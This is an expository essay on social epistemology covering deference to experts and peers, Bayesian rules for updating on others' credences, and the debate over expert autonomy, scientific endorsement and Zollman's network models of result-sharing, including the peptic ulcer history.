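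### Letting an authority's judgment replace one's own

Some philosophers think certain people's judgments should count as more than evidence. Zagzebski adapts an idea that the legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed for political authority. On this view, when a person recognises someone as an authority on a question, the authority's belief replaces her own reasons rather than being weighed together with them.

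The main argument for treating a peer's word as evidence is based on track records. Suppose an expert judges 90% of claims correctly and a novice judges 70% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree about 34% of claims, with the expert right about 27% and the novice right about 7%. Each time the novice overrules the expert, she gives up a 79% chance of being right for a 21% chance. If she always follows the expert, she is right 90% of the time, which is the best she can do by choosing between their answers on track record alone.

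Hardwig reaches a similar conclusion about laymen. A patient may raise an objection to the doctor's diagnosis, but only someone with medical training can judge whether the objection is any good. The patient may have to accept that the objection fails even though it still seems good to him. Hardwig doesn't think the patient should read up on his illness and make his own diagnosis. He allows some exceptions, such as when the expert is lying, has a stake in the outcome or is protecting colleagues.

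One objection is that replacing one's own reasons with an expert's judgment throws information away. In the example above, a novice who did this would be 90% confident every time. A novice who weighed both opinions correctly wouldn't overrule the expert either, but she would be about 95% confident when they agreed and 79% when they disagreed, and she would be right about that often in each case.

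Jennifer Lackey raises a different problem. If an authority says something outrageous, a person who has set aside her own reasons has no grounds for rejecting it. Zagzebski could answer that an outrageous statement is a sign that the speaker isn't an authority. But the listener can recognise it as outrageous only by using the reasons she was supposed to have set aside. Christoph Jäger adds that a good authority helps people understand a subject, which they can hardly do without thinking about the reasons.

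These objections are less serious for a novice, who may be unable to judge how much weight her own opinion deserves and will probably give it too much. *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) describes a case where complete deference is right. Two people share everything they know and agree on a probability. If only one of them then collects more evidence and arrives at a new probability, the other should adopt it, because it takes account of everything she knows and more.

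A novice and an expert are often in roughly this position, but two peers usually aren't. Each peer has done some work that the other hasn't, so if one adopts the other's opinion, her own work is wasted. And if one says 80% and the other says 20%, and each adopts the other's opinion, they will just swap opinions.

Hardwig's argument also applies less often in hard-to-check domains because the experts in many of these fields disagree most of the time. He grants that when experts disagree, a layman has no way to decide whom to believe and should suspend judgment if he can.

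Still, someone can be a peer on a question and a novice on part of it. Hardwig notes that experts constantly act as laymen within their own fields, as Thorne would have if he had taken Weiss's noise estimates on trust.

### Why the average can be the wrong answer

A peer's agreement can be a reason to become more confident. The Equal Weight View is often taken to mean averaging the two people's confidence, which doesn't account for this. Christensen gives the example of a doctor who is 97% sure of the right dose of a drug. She asks an equally qualified colleague to work it out independently, and the colleague is 96% sure of the same dose. This should obviously make her more confident, but averaging would lower her confidence to 96.5%.

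Easwaran and colleagues call this effect synergy. It occurs when people's opinions support each other, so that the reasonable conclusion lies outside the range of what any of them thought at first. They propose a rule called Upco, short for "updating on the credences of others", a credence being a degree of belief expressed as a probability. In the simplest case, if one person gives a claim probability *p* and a peer gives it *q*, both should move to

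*pq* / (*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)).

In terms of odds, this means multiplying one person's odds by the other's. The doctors have odds of about 32 to 1 and 24 to 1, so they should both move to nearly 800 to 1, a probability of more than 99.8%.

Averaging has another defect: the result can depend on the order in which someone meets her peers. Suppose she starts at 30% and has two peers, one at 50% and one at 80%. If she averages with the peer at 50% first, she ends at 60%. If she averages with the peer at 80% first, she ends at 52.5%. Multiplying odds, as Upco does, gives about 63% in either order. Pettigrew and Weisberg prove in *Jeffrey Pooling* that Upco is the only standard rule for combining opinions that avoids this problem, at least when a person uses her revised opinion to update her other beliefs in a standard way.

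The evidence in a peer's report depends on where she started. The simple form of Upco ignores this and treats a report of 50% as neutral, which is often wrong. Suppose you give a claim odds of 2 to 1, or about 67%, and a peer who started at 1 to 6 tells you that she is now at 1 to 2, or about 33%. Averaging and the simple form of Upco would both move you down to 50%.

But the peer's evidence made her more confident. It took her from 1 to 6 to 1 to 2, so it has a likelihood ratio of 3. If you haven't seen any of it and it is independent of what you have seen, you should multiply your own odds by 3. You end up at 6 to 1, or about 86%. The peer thinks the claim is probably false, and yet hearing from her should make you more confident that it is true. In general:

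your new odds = your odds × (peer's current odds ÷ peer's starting odds)

Easwaran and colleagues make this adjustment by moving what they call the break-even point, the report that should leave a listener's opinion unchanged. Here the break-even point is 1 to 6. In their example, three people planning a day at the beach in Southern California all know that it is sunny there about 80% of the time. If two of them say there is an 80% chance of sun on Saturday, the third has learned nothing new and should stay at 80%. Multiplying all three sets of odds would take her to 64 to 1, as though each had consulted a different weather forecast.

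The same adjustment matters in a field where nine in ten new approaches fail. If a colleague started from the usual 10% and now gives an approach a 30% chance, she has found evidence with a likelihood ratio of nearly 4 in its favour, though her estimate may sound pessimistic. A listener who averaged her 30% with his own 40% would lower his estimate when her evidence should raise it.

### What the listener has to know

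To use the adjusted rule, you have to know the peer's starting odds. The table shows what happens if your odds are 2 to 1, the peer reports 1 to 2, and her evidence is independent of yours.

| Peer's starting odds | Likelihood ratio of her evidence | Your new odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 3 | 6 to 1 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 2 to 1 | 1/4 | 1 to 2 |

The same report can therefore raise your confidence, leave it unchanged or lower it. In *Updating on the evidence of others*, Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024) think people learn each other's starting points more often than one might expect. Someone may say she used to doubt an idea and slowly came to accept it, even if she can't list everything that changed her mind. A field may also have a conventional starting point. It is usually worth asking a colleague what she thought before she looked into a question, as well as what she thinks now.

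If you don't know a peer's initial opinion, you can still multiply your odds by hers. Pettigrew and Weisberg show that you then take in her initial opinion along with her evidence, which may be what you want if you think she has good instincts. But if you both simply started from the field's received view, you will count that view twice.

You also have to trust how the peer read her evidence. Pettigrew and Weisberg assume that both people agree about how probable the evidence would be if each hypothesis were true. A peer whose odds that an approach works rose from 1:6 to 1:2 after a pilot experiment may have thought the result was three times as likely if the approach works as if it doesn't. If you would have thought the result equally likely either way, her change of mind shouldn't change your odds.

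Finally, you have to know how much of a peer's evidence you already have. Easwaran and colleagues imagine that you are 80% confident in a claim and that two peers have independently reached 60%. Upco, which multiplies the odds together, gives a combined confidence of 90%. But suppose the two peers talk to each other first and both move to 69%. Multiplying your odds by both of theirs now gives 95%, because it counts each peer's original opinion twice. Easwaran and colleagues correct for this by giving each peer half weight, which brings you back to 90%. They have no general formula for peers whose opinions partly overlap.

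Peers who share all their data can still learn from each other, but less than peers with separate data can. In another example from *Updating on the Credences of Others*, two meteorologists study the same weather data. Each is 75% sure that the data support a 60% chance of rain and 25% sure that they support 40%, so both say 55%. When they find that they agree, each becomes 90% sure that she has read the data correctly, and both move to 58%. If they had reached 55% from separate data, the simple rule would have taken them to about 60%. The difference grows as more people agree. A hundred meteorologists who read the same data this way could never get above 60%, but a hundred with separate data could become almost certain.

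Weatherson (2024) makes the point more generally in *Mixing Expert Opinion*, using three cases in which someone is willing to defer to either of two experts and then hears from both. Knowing that each expert is trustworthy isn't enough to determine what she should conclude, because that also depends on what she already believed about the relation between them.

A mistaken estimate of reliability can do even more damage. Under Upco, if everyone is 80% reliable, a listener should be exactly as confident in a claim when ten people all accept it as when 1,010 accept it and 1,000 reject it. Easwaran and colleagues say this is correct if everyone judges independently, although most people find the unanimous ten more convincing. I think most people would be right to doubt the larger group in practice.

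If 2,010 people were independent and 80% reliable, about 1,600 would take the same side. A nearly even split is overwhelming evidence that they are less reliable than that, or that many copied their opinions from the same few sources.

The arguments for trusting peers all depend on estimates of how reliable a peer is or how independent her evidence is. Hardwig's physicists had to know that their colleagues were competent, and Zagzebski's conscientious person has to recognise the same qualities in someone else. Elga's rule applies only after a researcher has decided who her peers are, and raising the odds from 2:1 to 6:1 is correct only if the two bodies of evidence are separate. When claims can't be tested for decades, a researcher has no track record from which to estimate a colleague's reliability. It may be just as hard for her to tell how much of the colleague's evidence she has already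 counted, since they have probably read the same papers and talked to the same people.

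## The case for experts who form their own verdicts

Some of this double counting would stop if colleagues reported what each had concluded before hearing from the others. Dellsén argues that experts should do this when people consult them as experts, giving opinions that come from their own assessment. They may still count colleagues' opinions as evidence when deciding what to believe, so his proposal is compatible with Zagzebski's argument that anyone who trusts herself should trust equally good peers.

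Doctors form their own verdicts when they give second opinions. A colleague's diagnosis of an ulcer gives a doctor some reason to believe that the patient has one, but she sets it aside because the patient wants her own reading of the symptoms and test results. If she let the diagnosis sway her, the patient would be hearing part of the first opinion twice. Jurors similarly disregard hearsay in reaching a verdict, even if it reasonably affects what they privately believe.

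### Belief and acceptance

The doctor may report a diagnosis that she doesn't believe, all things considered. To explain how she can do so honestly, Dellsén borrows the philosopher Jonathan Cohen's distinction between believing a claim and accepting it. Believing a claim means being disposed to feel that it is true, while accepting it means having a policy of using it as a premise when deciding what to do or think in a particular context.

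People can adopt a policy at will, but they usually can't choose what to believe. They can also accept a claim in one setting and not in another. A doctor may treat her diagnosis as given while advising a patient but not when discussing the case with colleagues, even though her belief about what is wrong with the patient stays the same.

Dellsén focuses on what he calls expert acceptance, which means treating a claim as given when speaking as an individual expert in the field. In his sense, an expert is autonomous to the extent that other experts' acceptance of a claim doesn't directly influence her own. She can still change her mind because of arguments in their papers, since that influence is indirect.

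This policy is easier to adopt than to carry out. A doctor who has heard another doctor suggest an ulcer may look harder for signs of one, and she could sincerely call her verdict independent when it isn't. She would do better to write it down before learning the other doctor's. Dellsén doesn't need experts to succeed completely, though, because he thinks even a slight increase in autonomy has some value.

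### Why independent agreement might count for more

An expert whose colleagues are as good as she is would be right at least as often by copying one of them as by forming her own verdict. Dellsén thinks that experts who form their own verdicts benefit other people instead. A theorist who studies cosmic rays, for example, relies on astronomers for observations, on particle physicists for facts about particles and on mathematicians for theorems. She can't check most of this, so she uses what the experts in each field agree on, and she needs their agreement to be a good sign of truth.

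The nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell held that a theory gains especially strong support when unrelated kinds of evidence all point to it. Dellsén applies the same idea to testimony and tries to prove that agreement among more autonomous experts is a better guide to truth. He compares two groups of equal size, both of which have examined the same evidence and accepted the same hypothesis. He measures the dependence within each group as

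dependence = probability that all members accept ÷ product of the members' individual probabilities of accepting

The result is 1 if the members' decisions are statistically independent, and greater than 1 if they tend to accept together. Dellsén treats lower dependence as greater autonomy. He then makes two assumptions in order to keep everything else equal:

- **Equal agreement on truth:** if the hypothesis is true, the two groups are equally likely to agree on it.
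- **Matched members:** each expert has a counterpart in the other group who is equally likely to accept the hypothesis, leaving open whether it is true.

Because the members match, the product of their individual probabilities is the same for both groups. The more autonomous group has lower dependence, so it must be less likely to reach agreement. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the hypothesis is true once everyone in a group has accepted it:

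P(true, given that all accept) = P(true) × P(all accept, given that it is true) ÷ P(all accept)

The hypothesis has the same prior probability for both groups, and by the first assumption, both groups are equally likely to agree if it is true. The more autonomous group is less likely to agree overall, which makes the denominator in Bayes' theorem smaller, so its agreement makes the hypothesis more probable than the other group's agreement does.

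Dellsén defends the matching assumption by arguing that it stops one group from being more biased towards the hypothesis than the other. Equal agreement on truth is meant to stop one group from simply knowing more. He concedes that autonomous experts may agree on fewer things and take longer to agree, and he doesn't try to work out when these drawbacks outweigh the benefit.

### The assumption that decides the result

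The algebra is correct, but Wright (2024) argues in *The Value of Independence between Experts* that the result depends entirely on assuming that the two groups are equally likely to agree on a true hypothesis. Once the members match, the more dependent group agrees more often. Its extra agreements could be on true hypotheses, false ones or some of each. Under the assumption, they must all be on false ones, so the more dependent group is bound to be a worse guide.

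One could instead assume that the groups are equally likely to agree on a *false* hypothesis. This seems just as neutral, but then all the extra agreements are on true hypotheses and the result reverses.

Suppose two experts assess a claim that is as likely to be true as false, and each accepts it with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false. If they judge independently, both accept it with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 if it is true and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 if it is false. When both accept the claim, the probability that it is true is therefore 0.64/0.73, or about 88%. The table shows how much this probability changes under three kinds of dependence between the experts.

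| How the verdicts relate | Both accept if true | Both accept if false | Dependence | Chance of truth when both accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.64 | 0.09 | 1.21 | 88% |
| Second expert copies the first | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.82 | 73% |
| Coincide only when the claim is true | 0.80 | 0.09 | 1.47 | 90% |
| Coincide only when the claim is false | 0.64 | 0.30 | 1.55 | 68% |

When the second expert copies the first, their agreement is worth exactly as much as the first expert's word alone, because both give 0.8/1.1, or 73%. The last row satisfies Dellsén's assumptions when compared with the independent pair, and the independent pair does better, as he proved. In the third row, the two pairs instead agree on falsehoods equally often, and the dependent pair does slightly better.

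In a real field, experts might agree on false claims because they all learned the same misleading argument as students. They might also agree on true claims, if some truths are obvious in the data to every competent person while mistakes come from individual slips. A listener therefore needs to know why experts' verdicts are dependent, not just that they are, to judge how much weight their agreement deserves.

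Wright suggests that it would be fairer to equalise expertise by assuming that matched experts are equally likely to accept the hypothesis when it is true. All four pairs in the table meet that condition, and their experts are also equally likely to accept the hypothesis when it is false. The value of their agreement still ranges from 68% to 90%, so no general result about dependence follows.

Dellsén replied to Wright that his own comparison applies only after both groups have agreed, so it doesn't matter if dependent groups reach correct agreements more often. But the last column of the table also assumes that both experts have agreed, and the reversal still appears there. Dellsén also has a weaker version of his assumption, which lets the dependent group agree on truths more often, provided its dependence is greater by a larger factor. Wright thinks this version has much the same fault.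 Once the members match, it is mathematically equivalent to the conclusion it is supposed to support.

Another problem is that Dellsén defines autonomy as freedom from direct influence, but his measure of dependence rises with anything that makes experts agree, including the truth. This is why even the independent pair in the table scores more than 1. Two infallible experts who had never met would score 2, more than the pair in which one expert copies the other.

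Part of Dellsén's conclusion still holds if the dependence comes from copying. Suppose the second expert copies the first expert half the time, regardless of whether the claim is true, and otherwise judges independently. Their agreement then makes the claim 79% probable, compared with 88% if both always judge independently and 73% if the second always copies. More generally, if two equally good experts are more likely to accept true claims than false ones, their agreement is weaker evidence the more one blindly copies the other. This result requires specifying how the experts influence each other, which Wright thinks a purely formal proof leaves out.

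### Why experts need different skills

Wright also thinks experts should decide for themselves, but for a reason that doesn't depend on statistical independence. Suppose Iris accepts a hypothesis just because Jill does. Iris may know something that counts against it that Jill doesn't, but she never uses that knowledge, so the group examines the hypothesis from fewer angles than it could have. Wright calls the mechanism critical triangulation. Other things being equal, a group that draws on more relevant critical viewpoints is less likely to wrongly accept a hypothesis.

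The case for independent verdicts depends on experts having different skills or background knowledge. Wright points out that ten identical experts deciding separately would be like one person checking the same evidence ten times, which might catch a slip but wouldn't add a new kind of evidence.

The difference can be large. Suppose every false claim in a field contains one flaw, which is equally likely to be in the statistics or in the apparatus. An expert misses 10% of the flaws in her own speciality and 90% of those in the other. Overall, each expert accepts half of all false claims, whichever speciality she has. The chance that a pair accepts a false claim then depends on who they are and how they decide:

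- If one expert copies the other, they both accept 50% of false claims.
- Two statisticians who judge separately both accept 41%.
- A statistician and an apparatus specialist who judge separately both accept 9%.

Two statisticians gain little from judging a claim separately because they miss the same flaws. In a small field where most people trained in a few laboratories, many independent verdicts may be much weaker evidence than they appear. Wright similarly argues that a committee of three macroeconomists from the US Federal Reserve is likely to offer fewer viewpoints on unemployment than a committee of one such macroeconomist, an experimental economist and a quantitative sociologist.

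Conversation can also help. Jill might rule out a rival hypothesis using facts that Iris already knows but hadn't put together. Their verdicts would then be statistically dependent, but Iris would still be autonomous because she judged the argument herself. Official committees may produce a less useful kind of agreement. Norway and Sweden often appoint groups of experts whose reports present a consensus, and Wright notes that members can feel pressure to go along with the others because a united front is valuable.

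Critical triangulation supports a weaker conclusion than Dellsén wanted. It gives a reason to expect fewer false agreements, but a group that thinks critically may also reach fewer true ones. Agreement becomes a better sign of truth only if the extra criticism prevents false agreements at a higher rate than it prevents agreements in general. Wright thinks this is plausible for real experts, since their perspectives should track the truth better than average, but it isn't guaranteed. In a hard-to-check domain, critics may find faults in every proposal, including ones that would have worked.

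### Whether the thinker benefits too

If the benefits go to other people, an expert might wonder what she gains by working out an answer she could have taken from a colleague. In *We Owe It to Others to Think for Ourselves*, Dellsén considers two possible gains and rejects both.

One suggestion is that a person can understand something only by thinking it through. Dellsén agrees that understanding takes mental effort, but he doesn't think it requires judging whether the material is true. A student can learn from a teacher how the rate at which COVID-19 spreads follows from the assumptions of a standard model, while taking the model itself on trust. His argument is convincing for an established model, but with an untried approach it is harder to separate understanding how it is supposed to work from judging whether it would.

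The other suggestion, from John Stuart Mill's defence of free speech, is that people who think for themselves will disagree, and disagreement makes everyone look for more evidence. Dellsén answers that a community can disagree as much as possible even if only two people think for themselves, as long as half of the others follow each of them. If the followers started judging for themselves, they might well come to agree.

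Dellsén also doubts that disagreement always helps. From the late nineteenth century until the 1920s, German vision researchers were split between followers of Hermann von Helmholtz and of Ewald Hering. Each side worked hard to convert the other, and neither took compromise theories seriously. Dellsén thinks the dispute probably held the field back, though he admits that nobody can be sure what the researchers would have found without it.

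He is quicker to dismiss the benefit of practice. Thinking about one question may make a person better at thinking about the next, but he replies that she could take the next answer from someone else too. That reply is weaker for researchers, who regularly face questions on which nobody else has an opinion. Matheson argues in *Why Think for Yourself?* that deliberating for oneself can benefit an inquirer whether or not it succeeds.

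Dellsén himself argues that experts should form their own verdicts for the benefit of others. He imagines a few powerful scientists proposing that humans are warming the climate, and all other climate scientists accepting the claim on their word. The 97% consensus would then give the public no more reason to believe the claim than the opinion of those few scientists did. The real consensus is trustworthy largely because thousands of scientists have assessed the claim for themselves, often using different evidence.

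This argument is about agreement among experts, and Dellsén accepts that expert opinion is of little use to laypeople when experts are divided. Experts in hard-to-check domains are often divided, but their independent verdicts can still help a peer who wants to combine them without double counting.

### Defending claims without believing them

Dellsén's doctor may not believe the diagnosis she reports, but she reached it by examining the patient. Dang and Bright (2021) argue in *Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors* that scientists may depart further from their beliefs. Their main example is the physicist William Henry Bragg, who argued in print between 1907 and 1912 that X-rays and gamma rays consisted mainly of neutral pairs of particles. Most physicists thought the rays were pulses in the ether, and Bragg knew that Charles Barkla's experiments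 favoured this view. In a private letter of 1910, he called his theory the best model anyone could then devise and said he had "no right to claim more". In 1912, physicists found that crystals diffract X-rays, which convinced them that the rays were waves.

Bragg's theory was wrong, but Dang and Bright think he was right to publish it. He had worked with higher-energy X-rays than Barkla, and their conflicting results helped physicists discover that the rays' energy depends on how they are produced. More generally, researchers who divide up the work on a hard question will often reach incompatible conclusions, and at most one can be true. Many findings in any scientist's field also turn out to be false. If she had to believe her conclusion before publishing it, she would need to be ignorant of that record or arrogant enough to think it didn't apply to her.

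Dang and Bright suggest a different standard. A scientist should imagine that her only evidence is her latest study, properly conducted, and the earlier work that her field expects her to check. She may publish a conclusion if that evidence would justify believing it. Like the doctor's second opinion, her conclusion is a verdict on limited evidence.

Buckwalter (2022), in *The Belief Norm of Academic Publishing*, defends the more traditional view that authors should believe their central claims. People form beliefs in response to evidence, so an author's belief is always at least a little evidence that a claim is true. The expectation also encourages authors to say only what they can support. Someone who has answered an objection to a theory she rejects can publish the answer without claiming that the theory is right. Buckwalter thinks Bragg may have followed this rule, since he hedged in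 print as well as in his 1910 letter. The evidence for this is mixed. In 1908 Bragg wrote of "experimental proof" that gamma rays were material, which is stronger than anything in the letter, but the letter doesn't establish what he believed two years earlier.

Researchers today also defend theories they are unsure of. The biologist Greger Larson and his colleagues wrote that genetics and archaeology reveal that people domesticated dogs twice. When asked how confident he was, Larson said that if he was being bold, it was "a 7 out of 10". In *Endorsement and Assertion*, Fleisher calls this attitude endorsement. A researcher who endorses a theory asserts it, feels obliged to defend it, reasons from it and plans her work around it. She does this to help the inquiry succeed, and she sticks with the theory through setbacks as long as she doesn't know it is false.

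Fleisher argues in *A Defense of Endorsement* that it can even be rational to endorse a theory one thinks is probably false. The theory may be worth pursuing because it is easy to test or because nobody else is working on it. Neither reason is evidence for the theory, and the second is, if anything, a reason to doubt it.

### What an advocate's word is worth

If colleagues may assert what they don't believe, their assertions carry less information. The peer in the earlier example asserted 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, so her word raised a claim's probability from 50% to 80%. Suppose she believed all the claims she asserted and no others, and now also advocates half of the claims she doesn't believe, for reasons unrelated to their truth. She will then assert 90% of true claims and 60% of false ones. The likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 1.5, and her word raises a claim's probability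 from 50% to only 60%, though her judgment is as good as before.

This would not trouble Fleisher. He thinks an advocate should expect her audience to argue with her theory rather than believe it on her word. He distinguishes advocacy from assertions that add to the field's shared evidence. A biologist who reports the result of a DNA test is asking people to rely on her, so she must meet a high standard. When she goes on to say that people domesticated dogs twice, she is inviting debate. Her colleagues can trust the report and examine the argument for the conclusion, so her influence on them is mostly indirect.

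This works well when everyone can tell testimony from advocacy. But a researcher who says "I've spent a year on this approach and it's going to work" is partly reporting what she found and partly advocating, and a newcomer may hear all of it as testimony. Fleisher argues that endorsement isn't insincere because it doesn't deceive anyone, but that depends on listeners knowing how researchers talk. Dang and Bright likewise warn people not to rely on the conclusions of scientific papers as if they were ordinary assertions.

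Fleisher says that people should act on their beliefs, rather than on what they endorse, when they bet, build things or advise governments. Someone deciding whether to spend three years on a colleague's approach is in an awkward position, because she is both taking part in the inquiry and betting her own time. She has good reason to ask the colleague how confident he is, as someone asked Larson.

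A researcher who asks a colleague whether an approach will work may get more than one honest answer. He might say that his own analysis gives it a 70% chance, that he lowers this to 40% after hearing what others think, and that he will keep defending it in print because nobody else is testing it. If she plans to consult the others herself, she should use the 70%, since the 40% already includes their opinions. If he is the only person she can ask, the 40% is probably the better guide. His decision to keep defending the approach gives her a reason to read his arguments, but hardly any further reason to believe him.

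## Whether a research community does better when it shares fewer results

When colleagues share their data, a listener no longer has to work out how much of what they say is advocacy. But according to the limited information thesis, it is sometimes a mistake for everyone in a field to see everyone else's results. The classic argument for the thesis is in Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007).

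Zollman begins with four medical researchers who can each work on an old treatment or a new one. They know how well the old treatment works, but not whether the new one is better. Their probabilities that it is better are 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each works on the treatment she thinks is better, so only the two most optimistic researchers test the new one. The new treatment is better, but both happen to get discouraging results. Each result had a 40% chance if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse, so its likelihood ratio is 2/3, and the two results together have a ratio of 4/9.

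If all four researchers see both results, their probabilities fall to about 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. Nobody favours the new treatment any more, so nobody tests it, and they never get the evidence that would correct them. The chance of this is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her probability would have fallen from 66% to about 56%, and she would have tested the new treatment again.

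The four went wrong because they could learn about the new treatment only by using it, not because they reasoned badly or received false data. If results had kept arriving regardless of what they believed, the bad luck would eventually have averaged out.

### How the model works

The economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal published the general version of this problem in 1998. They compared it to African farmers deciding whether to replace a familiar crop with a new seed. Choices of this kind are known as bandit problems, after the slang term for slot machines, because a gambler finds out how well a machine pays only by playing it. In Zollman's version, the steps are:

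1. Each researcher starts with a random probability that the new method is better than the old one.
2. She uses the new method if her probability is above 50%, and otherwise uses the old one.
3. She runs a batch of trials and counts the successes.
4. She looks at her own results and her neighbours', and updates her probability by Bayes' rule.
5. Everyone chooses again.

As in the model behind the independence thesis, the researchers share results but not opinions. If a neighbour goes back to the old method, the researchers don't consider that she may have seen bad results from somebody else.

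Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) reran Zollman's simulations and reported his settings in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*. The old method succeeds 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%, but the simulated researchers know only that the new method's rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. Telling which is very hard, because about 46% of the new method's 1,000-trial batches contain fewer than 500 successes, which makes it look worse than the old one. An average batch has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.008, so a researcher would need more than a thousand batches to get from even odds to 99.99% confidence.

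Bala and Goyal had proved that sharing more results can make an infinitely large community less reliable. If the researchers stand in a line and each sees only the results of the people on either side, the community is certain to settle on the better method, given some mild assumptions about their starting beliefs. If everyone can also see the results of a small group, which Bala and Goyal call a "royal family", the community has some chance of settling on the worse method, because a run of bad luck in that group can turn everyone away from the better one at once.

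### What the simulations found

Real communities are finite, so Zollman simulated small groups arranged in three ways:

- In a **cycle**, the researchers form a ring and each sees the results of two neighbours.
- A **wheel** is a cycle in which one researcher also exchanges results with everybody else.
- In a **complete network**, everyone sees everything.

He made the new method the better one and ran each network 10,000 times. A run succeeded when everyone was more than 99.99% sure that the new method was better, and failed when everyone had gone back to the old one. At every size he tried, the cycle succeeded most often, then the wheel, then the complete network. With ten researchers, the cycle succeeded about 97% of the time and the complete network about 89%.

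Since the complete network did worse than the wheel, having one very influential member can't be the main problem. Zollman checked this by simulating every possible network of three to six people. Among the six-person networks, the best predictor of success was density, the share of possible links that exist, and denser networks did worse. Whether some people had many more links than others made no difference. In four of the five most reliable networks, removing any one link would have split the group in two.

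Sparse networks do better because disappointing results spread slowly in them. Zollman compared the complete six-person network with the most reliable six-person network. After a disappointing round for the new method, about four times as many people changed methods in the complete network. When only one person was still using the new method, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have nobody using it in the next round.

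Sharing fewer results also slows the spread of accurate ones. Across the six-person networks, success rates ran from roughly 80% to 90%, while the average time to success ran from a few hundred rounds to more than a thousand. Some small gains in reliability took much more time. These figures cover only cases where the new method is better. If the old method is better, every network eventually returns to it, but a sparse one takes longer, and in medicine more patients would get the worse treatment in the meantime.

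Zollman doesn't think there is a general answer to how much delay a community should accept for more reliability. He also doesn't recommend cutting researchers off from each other completely, because a researcher with no neighbours who starts out doubting the new method will never test it or hear from anyone who has.

### Stubbornness as an alternative

In 2010 Zollman published a version in which the researchers are unsure about both methods and can learn from trials of either. Each researcher starts out as if she had already seen *α* successes and *β* failures with a method. She expects it to succeed at a rate of *α*/(*α* + *β*), which becomes (*α* + *s*)/(*α* + *β* + *n*) after *s* successes in *n* new trials. Zollman drew *α* and *β* at random between 0 and 4, so that a single batch of 1,000 trials would overwhelm anyone's starting opinion. After 10,000 rounds, everyone had again settled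 on the better method most often in the cycle and least often in the complete network.

In this version, researchers can return to a neglected method, but only if the leading method does worse than they expected. Suppose a researcher expects one method to succeed 75% of the time and another 25%, and the true rates are 75% and 80%. The first method performs as she expected, so she never has a reason to try the better one.

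Stubborn researchers can protect a group from early bad luck, just as limited sharing does. After seeing 8 successes in 12 trials, someone whose initial opinion is worth 4 successes and 4 failures will move from 50% to 60%, while someone whose opinion is worth 50 of each will move only to 52%. Zollman raised the upper limit on *α* and *β* in groups of seven. With a limit of 1,000, the networks ranked in their usual order. At around 3,000 they did about equally well, and by 7,000 the complete network was by far the best.

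The complete network improved because stubborn people don't drop a method after a few bad batches, and with everyone's data available they eventually accept the better one. The cycle got worse because its members were hard to persuade and had little evidence, so many groups still disagreed when the simulation ended. Their disagreement lasted a very long time but may not have been permanent. Zollman concluded that a group benefits from transient diversity, meaning that people should disagree long enough to give each method a fair trial and then stop. Limited sharing and stubbornness can each produce this, but combining them can make the diversity last too long.

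### The ulcer case

Zollman's historical example is research on peptic ulcers, which are sores in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine. From the late nineteenth century, some researchers suspected that bacteria caused them, and others suspected stomach acid. In 1954 Eddy Palmer, a prominent American gastroenterologist, reported that he had examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria living in the stomach lining. He had used a stain that shows the suspected bacteria poorly.

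According to the usual account, Palmer's study ended serious work on the bacterial hypothesis for decades. A Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics in 1958, apparently with great success, but he couldn't publish his results and the authorities fined him. In the 1980s Robin Warren and Barry Marshall identified the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*, which turned out to be the main cause of ulcers. Marshall drank a solution containing it, fell ill and cured himself with antibiotics. He and Warren won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

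Zollman thought everyone had behaved reasonably, since Palmer's study looked careful and the reports contradicting it were smaller. He suggested that researchers might have learned the truth sooner if fewer of them had read the study, or if more had been too stubborn to believe it.

Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease and its relevance for network epistemology*, found that there was hardly any bacterial research left for Palmer to end in 1954. They analysed 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discussed the idea in any detail. The usual account, which Šešelja and Straßer (2014) describe in *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease in the 1950s*, assumes instead that both hypotheses were active until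 1954, and that neither had yet made a decisive breakthrough or suffered a severe refutation.

By contrast, 145 of the papers contained the string "acid". The figure of four in 162 is striking even without this comparison, which is a little unfair because almost any paper about the stomach might mention acid, whereas Radomski and colleagues read each mention of bacteria to see whether it concerned the cause of ulcers.

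Researchers had also turned away from bacteria for other reasons. Earlier bacteriologists had blamed the wrong microbes, and nobody could replicate their results. From 1943, surgeons could treat ulcers fairly effectively by cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion. Many doctors blamed stress, especially after ulcers became common among soldiers in the Second World War. Researchers were also coming to think that ulcers had several causes at once, which doesn't fit well with a model of two rival methods.

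The search covered only English-language papers in one database, and it doesn't show when or why the bacterial hypothesis declined. Well-known failures to replicate may have contributed, as in Zollman's model, although the claims being tested were about the wrong microbes. Still, the ulcer case is now poor evidence that sharing results too widely harms science.

Radomski and colleagues think a replacement example would be hard to find. Scientists also neglected Mendel's genetics and continental drift for a long time, but apparently not because they saw too many misleading results. A study that more people read will also have more critics as well as more believers. Two researchers had already warned about the stain in 1940, in a paper that Palmer cited. If many people were still working on bacteria in 1954, it is odd that none of them noticed the problem. In the model, nobody can find a fault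 in a study, because every study is sound and errors come only from bad luck.

### How hard the problem has to be

Zollman wrote that the cycle would beat the complete network whatever the gap between the two methods. Rosenstock and colleagues tested this by running the model at least 10,000 times at each of many settings, and found that the cycle's advantage disappears quickly as the better method becomes easier to recognise. The table shows this for ten researchers running batches of 1,000 trials, when the old method succeeds 50% of the time.

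| New method's success rate | Batches that make it look worse than the old one | Likelihood ratio of an average batch | Cycle's advantage in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.1% | 46% | 1.008 | About 8 percentage points |
| 51% | 25% | 2.2 | Under 2 percentage points |
| 52.5% | 5% | About 150 | None detected |

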